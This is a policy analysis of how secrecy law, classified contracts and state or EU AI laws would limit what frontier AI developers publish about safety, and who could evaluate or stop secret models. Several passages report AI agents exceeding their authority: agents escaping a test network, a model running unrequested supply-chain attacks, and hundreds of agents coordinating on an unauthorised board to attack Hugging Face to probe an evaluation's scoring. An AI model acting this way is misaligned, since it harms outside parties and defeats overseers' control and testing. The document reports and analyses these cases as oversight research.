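Companies already keep a good deal secret without a government order. Anthropic leaves tests of nuclear weapons knowledge to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US agency, and did not publish the results, according to its May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models. That seems a proper use of the exception. But no outside body decides whether a company has used the exception properly, so a government that wanted more secrecy would often need only the company's agreement.

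### Classification by executive order

Most American secrets are classified under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 and the White House's *21st Century Government* reproduces. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, still treated the order as the governing text in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* in August 2026.

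An official can classify information only if it meets four conditions:

- The official has the authority to classify. The president, the vice president and agency heads have it, and they can delegate it in writing.
- The US government owns or controls the information, or the information was "produced by or for" it.
- The information concerns a listed subject, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
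- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The list of subjects that can be classified would exclude very little about a frontier model, because it includes the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to national security, which describes most of a system card. The condition about ownership and control is therefore a private developer's main protection. If a company uses its own money and staff to test its own model, the government does not own the results, and the company did not produce them for the government. An official who finds the results alarming can ask the company not to publish them but cannot classify them on that basis alone.

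A classified contract changes this, because the company then produces information for the government. A contractor's employee who writes something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Employees who summarise information that is already classified must carry the marking over to the new document. A paragraph based on a classified test could therefore make part of a safety team's own system card classified.

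After a takeover, the government would own nearly all of the developer's information. Classifying any of it would still require meeting the other three conditions, so a takeover would not make every document secret. The order also bars officials from classifying information if they have significant doubt about the need, and from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security.

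The order bans classification meant to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment, but this protection is limited. Exceeding a voluntary threshold breaks no law, so the main obstacle for an official who wanted to hide the breach would be the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment. That ban depends on the purpose of the classification, and the same report will often contain both an embarrassing admission and a real military secret.

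Enforcement is mostly internal. People with authorised access may challenge a marking, and the order protects them from retribution, but whistleblowing law determines whether they can also warn outsiders. Members of the public can request a declassification review and make a final appeal to an interagency panel. Agency heads can appeal the panel's decisions to the president. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Someone who requests a document under the Freedom of Information Act can ask a judge to check its classification, but judges usually defer to officials on national security.

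### Secrecy rules that reach private companies

Nuclear information is the main exception to the ownership test. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, or the use of fissile material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who wrote the information or paid for it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it.

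The government tested this power against a magazine in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and *The Progressive* planned to publish his article. That March, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, issued an injunction against publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would restrict free speech but leave time to correct the error.

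The government dropped the case in September, after a Madison newspaper published a letter with much of the same information. The magazine printed the article that November. No appeals court decided the case, so the constitutional limits of the born-secret rule remain unsettled. The precedent is awkward for both sides because a court did stop a private publisher, but the order lasted only about six months and did not keep the information secret.

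A developer could create Restricted Data by accident if its model gave a correct answer about warhead design during a test. The developer would then have to protect the transcript, but it could probably still report that it had tested for nuclear risks. The rules on Restricted Data would not cover a model's ability to design a virus or break into a network. Congress has never passed a born-secret law for AI, and an executive order could not easily replace one, because the president would need a legal basis for silencing people who have no connection with the government.

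The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies may inspect the application, and the Patent Office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret if an agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. The orders last a year and can be renewed, and violating one can bring up to two years in prison. Just over 6,000 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, up from about 5,100 in 2010, according to official figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

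An invention secrecy order could stop a developer from describing a new training method or safeguard, but only if the developer had applied for a patent on it. AI companies often keep such methods as trade secrets instead. The Invention Secrecy Act does not apply to thresholds or test scores, because nobody can patent them.

| Rule | Private developer without government work | Developer with a classified contract | After a takeover |
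|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Does not cover its own findings | Covers information it produces for the government | Can cover most documents that meet the other conditions |
| Restricted Data | Covers nuclear weapons data from any source | Same | Same |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Covers inventions in patent applications | Same | Same, but the state has less need of it |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Covers what the developer agreed to | Usually part of the contract | Employees sign one to obtain a clearance |

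The government can also restrict a model without restricting what its developer publishes. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. American export rules generally exempt published information, so a company under such an order could probably still publish its framework.

### The government's secret framework

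A smaller version of this problem already exists under the voluntary framework that the executive order of June 2026 set up for testing models before release. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers may never learn the results, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. In that case, they couldn't publish them.

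In August the White House decided not to release the framework and to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies may reveal that they took part but don't have to, and they have no duty to publish the results of a review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and had found the process "productive".

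A non-profit organisation sued for the documents on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement.

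*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known site Bot Mutiny, gives the most detailed account of the refusal. The government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. It claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. It also relied on a cybersecurity law and on the confidentiality of presidential and legal advice. Another 28 records identified the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model, and the government argued that these names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

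This secrecy doesn't prevent a signatory from publishing its own framework or test results. But it makes it hard for the company to explain a change to its framework that was prompted by something it learned in the government's process. Suppose it lowers its cyber threshold after seeing a classified assessment. The company owes the public its reasons, but it can't disclose the main one. It could honestly write that it had acted on government information it was not free to publish, but readers couldn't judge whether the change was sensible.

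The government has also stopped publishing some of its own tests. In June, after press reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been told to stop publishing research, a Republican senator asked two White House officials to let it continue (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November the centre had stopped, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Readers of a company's system card have therefore lost one of the few official sources they could compare it with.

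### A framework and system card, item by item

A developer might publish a framework and a system card for a commercial model, then build a more capable version under a classified contract. The table lists statements the developer might publish about the commercial model alongside the likely equivalents for the classified one.

| Item | Commercial model | Classified model | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
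| Threshold definition | "The model can replace a scarce expert in a weapons project" | Same wording, perhaps without examples | Stays public |
| Evaluation score | "71% on our laboratory test; our limit is 80%" | "The model is below our threshold" | Summary at best |
| Mitigation details | "A filter screens each answer, and two people must approve any access to the weights" | "We use access controls and monitoring" | Summary |
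| Incident report | "An agent left its test network for six hours" | Nothing | Disappears |
| Reasons for a change | "We raised the limit because our old test was too easy" | "We updated the limit after a review" | Disappears in substance |

Threshold definitions have the best chance of staying public, because they describe a danger in general terms and reveal little about any particular model. De Mooy notes that American export rules have for decades used public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The Pentagon similarly publishes its directive on autonomous weapons but rarely its reviews of individual weapons. A very specific military threshold might still reveal something. For instance, one based on breaking into a named type of missile system would indicate that the military wants to be able to attack that system.

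An exact score is more sensitive because a rival could learn from it how capable the model is and perhaps where it is weak. A statement that the model passed reveals much less, but readers must trust the developer's test, its scoring and its judgment of what the score means. An outside expert who saw a score of 71% against a limit of 80% could object that the test was too easy or the margin too small, but would have nothing to examine if told only that the score was "below our threshold".

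Companies already summarise how they protect model weights, and they should. But a list of what a military version refuses to do could reveal which tasks the armed forces want, so the government would probably keep it secret. The public should at least learn that the military version refuses fewer requests than the commercial one.

Incidents are the information most likely to go unpublished. An accident on a classified network may have no outside witnesses, and the report will usually describe the network, details of which may be classified. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the victim was an outside company that could speak freely about it. The ban on using classification to conceal administrative error should protect a plain statement that an accident happened, but someone with access would first have to insist on it.

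Officials can easily withhold the reasons for changing a threshold because they don't have to classify the whole document; they can publish the new threshold and leave out the explanation. If the limit moved from 80% to 90%, a reader couldn't tell whether the developer had found a better test, which would be ordinary maintenance, or the ministry wanted the model by spring, which would defeat the purpose of having a threshold.

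Officials can also classify a combination of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that needs protection. For example, a series of dated public pass marks might show how fast a military programme was advancing. The government could therefore object to a complete system card even after approving each line, provided it owned or controlled the information.

### Documents already in public

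A government that took over a developer could not, in practice, make the developer's published frameworks secret again, because journalists, researchers and foreign governments already have copies. Executive Order 13526 restricts the reclassification of documents that the government has declassified and released. An agency head must approve each reclassification in writing, and the agency must be able to recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it. This rule does not directly cover documents that a private company published before the state owned it, but an agency could not meet the recovery condition for a framework that thousands of people have downloaded.

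The Commitments require a public update when a signatory changes its approach, so it cannot simply leave the old framework online and stop following it, though that would be easier. Readers might keep treating the old framework as current for months, particularly if the signatory had previously updated it only once or twice a year. Outsiders cannot tell an unchanged policy from an abandoned one unless the signatory regularly confirms which version is in force.

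Former employees could discuss what the company had published, but those who had signed secrecy agreements might not be able to confirm whether it was still true. A leak would not free them to speak, because unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information.

### Publication duties in state and European law

Some of these promises are now legal duties in California. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. They must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, so explaining changes is no longer voluntary for them. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation.

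SB 53 also lets a developer redact material to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets, or to comply with federal law. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, under which a reader might not learn that anything is missing.

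The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. A classified contract could therefore exempt a military model from much of the law. After a full federal takeover of the developer, California would probably have no power over it, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies.

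SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, which could still matter for a company that remains private. A developer with a secret model above its threshold could stay silent about it, but would take a legal risk by announcing that all its models were below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, so it also requires published frameworks and allows redactions. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Those reports go to officials, so the public may not hear of an incident sooner despite the shorter deadline.

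The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company runs them. The Act would still cover a model used by an army if the developer also sold it to European businesses, but the developer would owe the EU little or no information about a separate military version. Even for civilian models, the EU's code of practice has developers send most safety documents to the Commission's AI Office and requires them to publish summaries only where doing so helps to manage the risk.

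None of these laws would override a valid classification decision. They mainly stop a company that also does secret work from using that work as an excuse to withhold its commercial documents.

British secrecy law depends more on a person's position than on a formal test of who owns the information. The Official Secrets Act 1989 bars officials and government contractors, under criminal penalty, from making certain damaging disclosures about defence, security or foreign relations, and it has no public-interest defence. The Act would cover Google DeepMind's staff if they worked on a government contract, but it would not ordinarily apply to their reporting on the company's own models.

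China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers defence, science and technology, and economic development. It applies to private companies whether or not they have a government contract. A Chinese signatory would therefore be much less certain about what it could safely publish, and might leave out test results even if no one had told it to.

### Secrecy as a safeguard

Some secrecy makes models safer. A public description of the defences around model weights would help a thief, and a full record of a successful biological or cyber test could give an attacker the dangerous information the model produced. Signatories commit in Paragraph III to strong security for unreleased weights, and publishing such details to meet their transparency commitment would undermine it.

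Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the government's secret framework partly on these grounds. The columnist thinks its real use is to give the government early notice of new capabilities. These could help with both cyber attack and defence, and a government would want to keep them private anyway. He concedes that countries don't approve medicines by secret methods, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence. His argument is convincing for the test questions and the vulnerabilities they uncover, but much weaker for the level at which a test result should stop a release, because a hacker gains almost nothing from knowing it.

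Suppose a single report describes a new method of attack, gives the model's score and concludes that the residual risk is above the threshold. Only the description of the attack would directly help a criminal. If an official marks the whole report Secret, this keeps the attack from criminals but also hides the conclusion from the public, and the developer can continue in breach of paragraph IV without anyone outside knowing.

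American classification rules offer a way to separate secret material from what can be published. Each classified document should show which portions are secret, and if only a small amount is secret, officials should put it in a separate annex whenever practicable. A developer doing classified work could publish its thresholds, state whether a model had exceeded them and whether work had continued, and put the methods in the annex. It could then follow paragraph VII of the Commitments by sharing the annex with trusted actors who had clearances.

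Publication is harder when the model's existence is itself secret. Announcing that the model had crossed a cyber threshold would reveal to a rival state that it existed and roughly what it could do. A government could reasonably refuse to make such announcements about individual models, but it could publish each year how many models had exceeded a threshold and how many of those had work continue anyway. The United States already publishes the number of secret inventions without describing them.

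## Outside evaluation when models and results are secret

An annual count of models above the threshold would be much more credible if someone outside the programme had checked it. Paragraphs I, VII and VIII of the Commitments mention outside parties, but each signatory decides how large a role they play. Secrecy rules limit that role further. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Few of the people who normally test frontier models have access to those networks.

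### The promises about outsiders

A developer can keep the main promise in paragraph I, which is to assess a model's risks before deployment, even if the model is secret. A state laboratory can test such a model itself, and may understand how people will use it better than a private supplier whose military customer tells it very little. However, the laboratory has no duty to commission outside evaluations. In AGORA's copy of the text, the possible evaluators include "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", so a government could nominate its own contractor.

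Under paragraph VII, developers should share details they cannot publish with trusted actors, which partly makes up for secrecy. When a private company does this, someone who doesn't profit from the model sees the details. After a government takeover, the developer could keep the commitment by sending them to another office of the government that owns it, and nobody outside that government would need to see them.

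An internal check can still have some value, because agencies have different duties and often distrust each other. A physicist at the energy department has little reason to hide a defence project's problems. But both agencies answer to the same head of government, who can settle their disagreements without making them public.

Paragraph VIII is even easier to satisfy, because a developer that involves no outsiders only has to say so. A state laboratory could do that every year and comply fully with the wording, but it would defeat the paragraph's purpose. The paragraph belongs to a group of promises meant to make signatories "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments".

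Two promises in the preamble are stricter because they omit the words "as appropriate". Signatories commit to "internal and external red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for severe and novel threats, and to giving third parties incentives to find and report vulnerabilities. A developer that used no outsiders would therefore comply with paragraph VIII but break its promise on external red-teaming, unless it counted another government agency as external.

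### Access for each group of outsiders

Independent evaluators need a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor them for an American security clearance, and they normally have to be US citizens. Officials close to the project usually decide whether an evaluator also has a need to know. People with access to the most sensitive material agree to submit related writing for official review before they publish it.

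The government can also withdraw a clearance. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to review the merits of such decisions. An evaluator who wants to keep working on secret models therefore has a reason to be careful about criticising the agency that sponsors the clearance.

Private evaluators such as METR could work as cleared contractors, but both the organisation and its staff would need clearances, and foreign funding could complicate the application. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory government reviews, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is probably right for now, but the government decides who gets a clearance, so the shortage of cleared testers is partly its own choice.

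Academics face additional problems. Many AI researchers at American universities are foreign citizens, and some universities, including Stanford, don't accept secret research on campus. A researcher who may never be able to publish a result also has less reason to spend a year on it.

Civil society groups have the worst prospects because they rarely have a sponsor. If a safety framework stayed public, they could still judge whether it was adequate, as Stelling and colleagues did when they scored twelve frameworks, but they could not find out whether a secret project followed it.

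The home government's testers can get clearances most easily but are the least independent. In the United States, the main civilian testers work at a small Commerce Department centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. Some observers think a closer relationship with the president could bring it more money and attention. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings.

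Foreign institutes depend on what the United States agrees to share. American officials can mark a document as not releasable to foreign nationals, which excludes even cleared experts from allied governments. If they share a classified result, the recipient needs American permission to publish it. The British institute produced some of the most informative public tests of 2026, but it would be among the first evaluators to lose access under the foreign-national restriction.

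### Published evaluations of 2026

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the takeover would take a person about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

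The institute also tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, the model sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on), though nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside the scope of its task. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

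The figures show that Astra was much more likely than the older model to exceed its instructions when nothing blocked it. They don't measure the released product, which has filters, but they are useful because a government might want the model without filters. The institute published them on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but at the time, outsiders could not use them to judge its decision to release the model.

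METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack looked further inside a developer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers. Better protection of the answer key would therefore not by itself have removed their reason to attack.

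Hugging Face could describe the intrusion from its side, but it could hardly have known what the agents had written to one another. If the evaluation had run on a classified network, METR would have needed cleared staff to read the messages and official permission to publish the numbers. A government investigator might have reached the same conclusion, but the public would have had no independent account to compare with OpenAI's report.

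### American arrangements in December 2026

Under the White House order of 2 June, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". These partners are different from the trusted actors in paragraph VII. The government and the developer select them for early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure, so they use the model more than they evaluate it.

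The order's classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out biological risk and a model's tendency to act outside its authority. A bad result also gives the government no new power to stop the developer.

A longer review was politically difficult. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing of a nearly identical order a few hours before the ceremony planned for 21 May. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had told him that its 90-day window would slow American laboratories as they compete with China. Three days after signing the June order, Trump signed a directive to speed up military use of AI and, the same day, raised the idea of a public ownership stake in the companies. The government could therefore end up reviewing models that it buys from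 companies it partly owns.

The framework's secrecy has also made it harder for some developers to take part. The White House briefed leading companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company without a briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

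Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with a Republican colleague on 10 November, would make reviews mandatory. Developers would give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would also examine chemical, biological and radiological risks, and would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first. Its reviews would also be less independent if the military is the customer, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

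The White House Accord of 29 September relies on an auditor instead of a government agency. Signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This assessment is narrower than the one in paragraph IV of the Commitments, because an auditor could find that every control worked as designed even though the model's residual risk was above the threshold.

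The Accord leaves most details to the companies. It creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the Accord's four layers includes a promise to publish the auditor's findings. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so two Seoul signatories with large government businesses remain outside the Accord.

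On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). State and federal legislation may make the audits stricter. California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

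Amodei committed Anthropic in September to admitting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work within the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators inside a company can see training runs and internal use that an evaluator of a finished model would miss. But the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press pointed out. METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic in November also suggests that evaluators with good access may not be able to publish all the evidence behind their conclusions.

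The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates federal policy and doesn't routinely test models. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and one of his three deputies is Emil Michael, who conducted the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and the group has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times. Its reported charter also raises the possibility of legally requiring laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, which would give officials more information than the voluntary review does. However, the group includes officials from the Pentagon, which is the military customer, and has made no known promise to publish its report.

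| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Promise to publish findings | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order | Government | None | Loses its purpose, because the state already has the model |
| Auditor under the Accord | Company | None | Continues only if officials want an auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Company | Depends on the agreement with the company | Need clearances and officials' permission |
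| Super Intelligence Force | President | None known | Continues in the same chain of command as the developer |
| Commerce Department testing centre | Government | None at present | Continues, with one agency testing another's model |

The voluntary review, the Accord's audit and the embedded evaluators all depend on the developer staying private. The Accord's board committee is the clearest case, because a developer run as a government office would have no board. A compulsory order would do less damage because the company would keep its board and its auditor, although the auditor could not examine a classified project without a security clearance.

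### Reviewers with clearances

A government that wanted outside checks on a secret model could use bodies that already handle classified information. The table describes American examples, and most allied governments have rough equivalents of some of them.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it publish? | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Energy Department employs the testers | A model's answers about nuclear weapons | Rarely in detail | No, but the developer can act on its warning |
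| Cleared expert panel | President or an agency head | Usually what the agency shows it | What officials approve | No |
| Allied institute | Foreign government | What the United States agrees to share | With American consent | No, but its government can refuse to use the model |
| Inspector general | President, with Senate approval, in large departments | Most of the department's records | Usually an unclassified version | No |
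| Congressional committee | Each chamber, through its party leaders | What the executive provides or a subpoena obtains | Sometimes, after a vote | Only if Congress passes a law or cuts funding |

The best working example of outside evaluation under secrecy is Anthropic's work since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency maintains the American nuclear arsenal, so it knows which answers about warheads are correct and dangerous. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) reports that the two jointly built a filter that separated concerning nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests, a figure Anthropic could publish without revealing the questions.

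This arrangement works partly because the agency has secret knowledge that the company lacks and has no obvious reason to want a more dangerous chatbot. It suits other risks less well. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it also spies on foreign networks and could want the capability it is testing for. No agency has comparable secret knowledge about models that act outside their authority, so there is less reason to keep private evaluators away from that subject. If the government took over a developer, the nuclear testers could continue, but a minister could overrule their warning.

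Expert panels have a mixed record. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members had the clearances and the expertise, but President Truman approved the work three months later. The public could not read the report until the 1970s. In 1954 the commission refused to restore Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was part of the case against him.

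The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency with cleared members, had more success. In January 2014 it published a report calling for an end to the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and Congress ended the programme the next year. It helped that Edward Snowden's leaks had already made the programme public. The board's members served fixed terms, but in January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving it without a quorum.

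A panel for frontier AI would need at least the right to publish, without technical details, whether it agreed that a model's residual risk was below the threshold. The panel still could not stop the project, but if it disagreed, an official who wanted to proceed would have to do so despite the public objection of qualified people.

Allies could provide reviewers whom the American president can't dismiss. Britain and the United States have already shared very sensitive material, exchanging information on nuclear weapon design under a 1958 agreement. Such cooperation would probably suit a model that both governments planned to use, but it would be harder to arrange for one that gave the United States an advantage over its allies as well as its rivals. State ownership might increase the demand for foreign checks. Buntz quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that nobody would trust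 an American AI company partly owned by the government. But an ally that relied on American intelligence might hesitate to publish a damaging result, even with permission.

Inspectors general investigate waste, misconduct and lawbreaking inside government departments. After a takeover, the developer's test records would belong to the department they oversee, so they could compare a signed risk assessment with the underlying results. They could also interview the engineers who ran the tests. The secretary of defense can block some of their investigations on national security grounds but must tell Congress. They are also vulnerable to dismissal. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

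Members of Congress can receive classified information without a security clearance, but their staff need one. A determined committee can learn a lot but may be slow to publish it. In December 2012, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages on the CIA's treatment of detainees. It released a redacted summary two years later, after a long dispute with the executive, and the full report remains secret. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has less control over publication, because the prime minister can require it to leave out sensitive material.

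A two-year delay would be far too long for a training run that lasts months. Congress can act faster through the budget. Of the reviewers in the table, only Congress can stop a project against the president's wishes, provided it has the votes to override a veto. In 2003 it defunded Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme for finding terrorists by searching large collections of personal data. Some of the work continued under the classified intelligence budget, which few members of Congress examined closely.

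## Safety authority and the duty to obey inside a state programme

Congress can end a project by cutting its budget, but that takes months. Only people inside the developer can stop the work on the day a test goes badly. Paragraph VI of the Commitments concerns these people. Under it, signatories adhere to the first five paragraphs and assign roles and resources for doing so, but it doesn't require that anyone in a safety role be able to overrule the person in charge. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* assessed companies' compliance paragraph by paragraph but skipped this one as "too meta to evaluate".

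A state programme could meet much of paragraph VI more easily than a company could, since government departments routinely assign responsibilities and often have large budgets. The other paragraphs would be harder to follow, because after a takeover the people in safety roles would also have to obey orders.

### Who can stop a model at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the residual risk. The board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a further safeguard. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, can halt a release even if the model is within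 the published thresholds. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so some of these details may have changed.

Anthropic divides the decision between its chief executive and a responsible scaling officer. Version 2.2 of its policy made this officer responsible for approving training and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, and receiving staff reports of non-compliance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares designed to let it elect a majority of the board.

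| Who | Power in the private company | Likely position after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Takes or approves the final decision | An official whom a minister can dismiss |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Staff whose advice the official can reject |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Approves decisions jointly with the chief executive | A subordinate of the programme's head |
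| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | No role, unless a new law creates one |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors | No power once the state holds all the shares |

A takeover would therefore remove the people who can overrule the chief executive but keep those who advise him. The government could retain every safety employee and increase their budget, and still leave nobody able to say no. Under a compulsory order, the committee and the trust would remain in place but could not release the company from its legal duty to comply.

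### What soldiers and officials may refuse

Staff in uniform would have the least freedom to refuse orders. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, punishes anyone who violates a lawful general order or regulation, or who knowingly disobeys another lawful order from a member of the armed forces. Violating a general order can bring a dishonourable discharge and two years' confinement. An order is unlawful if it conflicts with the Constitution, a statute or a superior's lawful order, or if the person giving it lacks the authority. Courts-martial presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime, so a soldier who refuses an order bears the risk of being wrong about its legality.

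In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused an order to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia because he believed it was unlawful. A court-martial convicted him, and in 2001 the highest military appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that the judge decides whether an order is lawful. New based his argument on the Constitution and a statute, neither of which would be available to an engineer in uniform who refused to restart a training run because of the Seoul Commitments.

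Most engineers in a state programme would probably be civilians, who have a limited right to refuse orders. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), a manager may not punish an employee for refusing an order that would require the employee to violate "a law, rule, or regulation". The provision used to cover only orders to violate a "law". Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, had refused to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor because he thought the order would breach procurement regulations. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that "law" meant a statute, so the provision did not protect him. Congress added "rule, or regulation" in 2017.

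A binding federal regulation was not enough to protect Rainey under the old wording, so a company's voluntary pledge can hardly be enough under the new one. Exceeding a Seoul threshold does not in itself break any law, rule or regulation. An employee could still refuse an order that was illegal, such as one to use the model to develop a biological agent as a weapon.

The right to refuse also depends on where the government puts the programme. The statute excludes the CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies, as well as confidential and policy-making posts elsewhere. An engineer at the Energy Department would normally be protected, while one doing the same work at the NSA would not.

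### Turning a threshold into a regulation

The government could change this by adopting the thresholds as a regulation. American agencies must follow their own binding regulations until they properly change them, a rule called the *Accardi* principle after a 1954 Supreme Court case.

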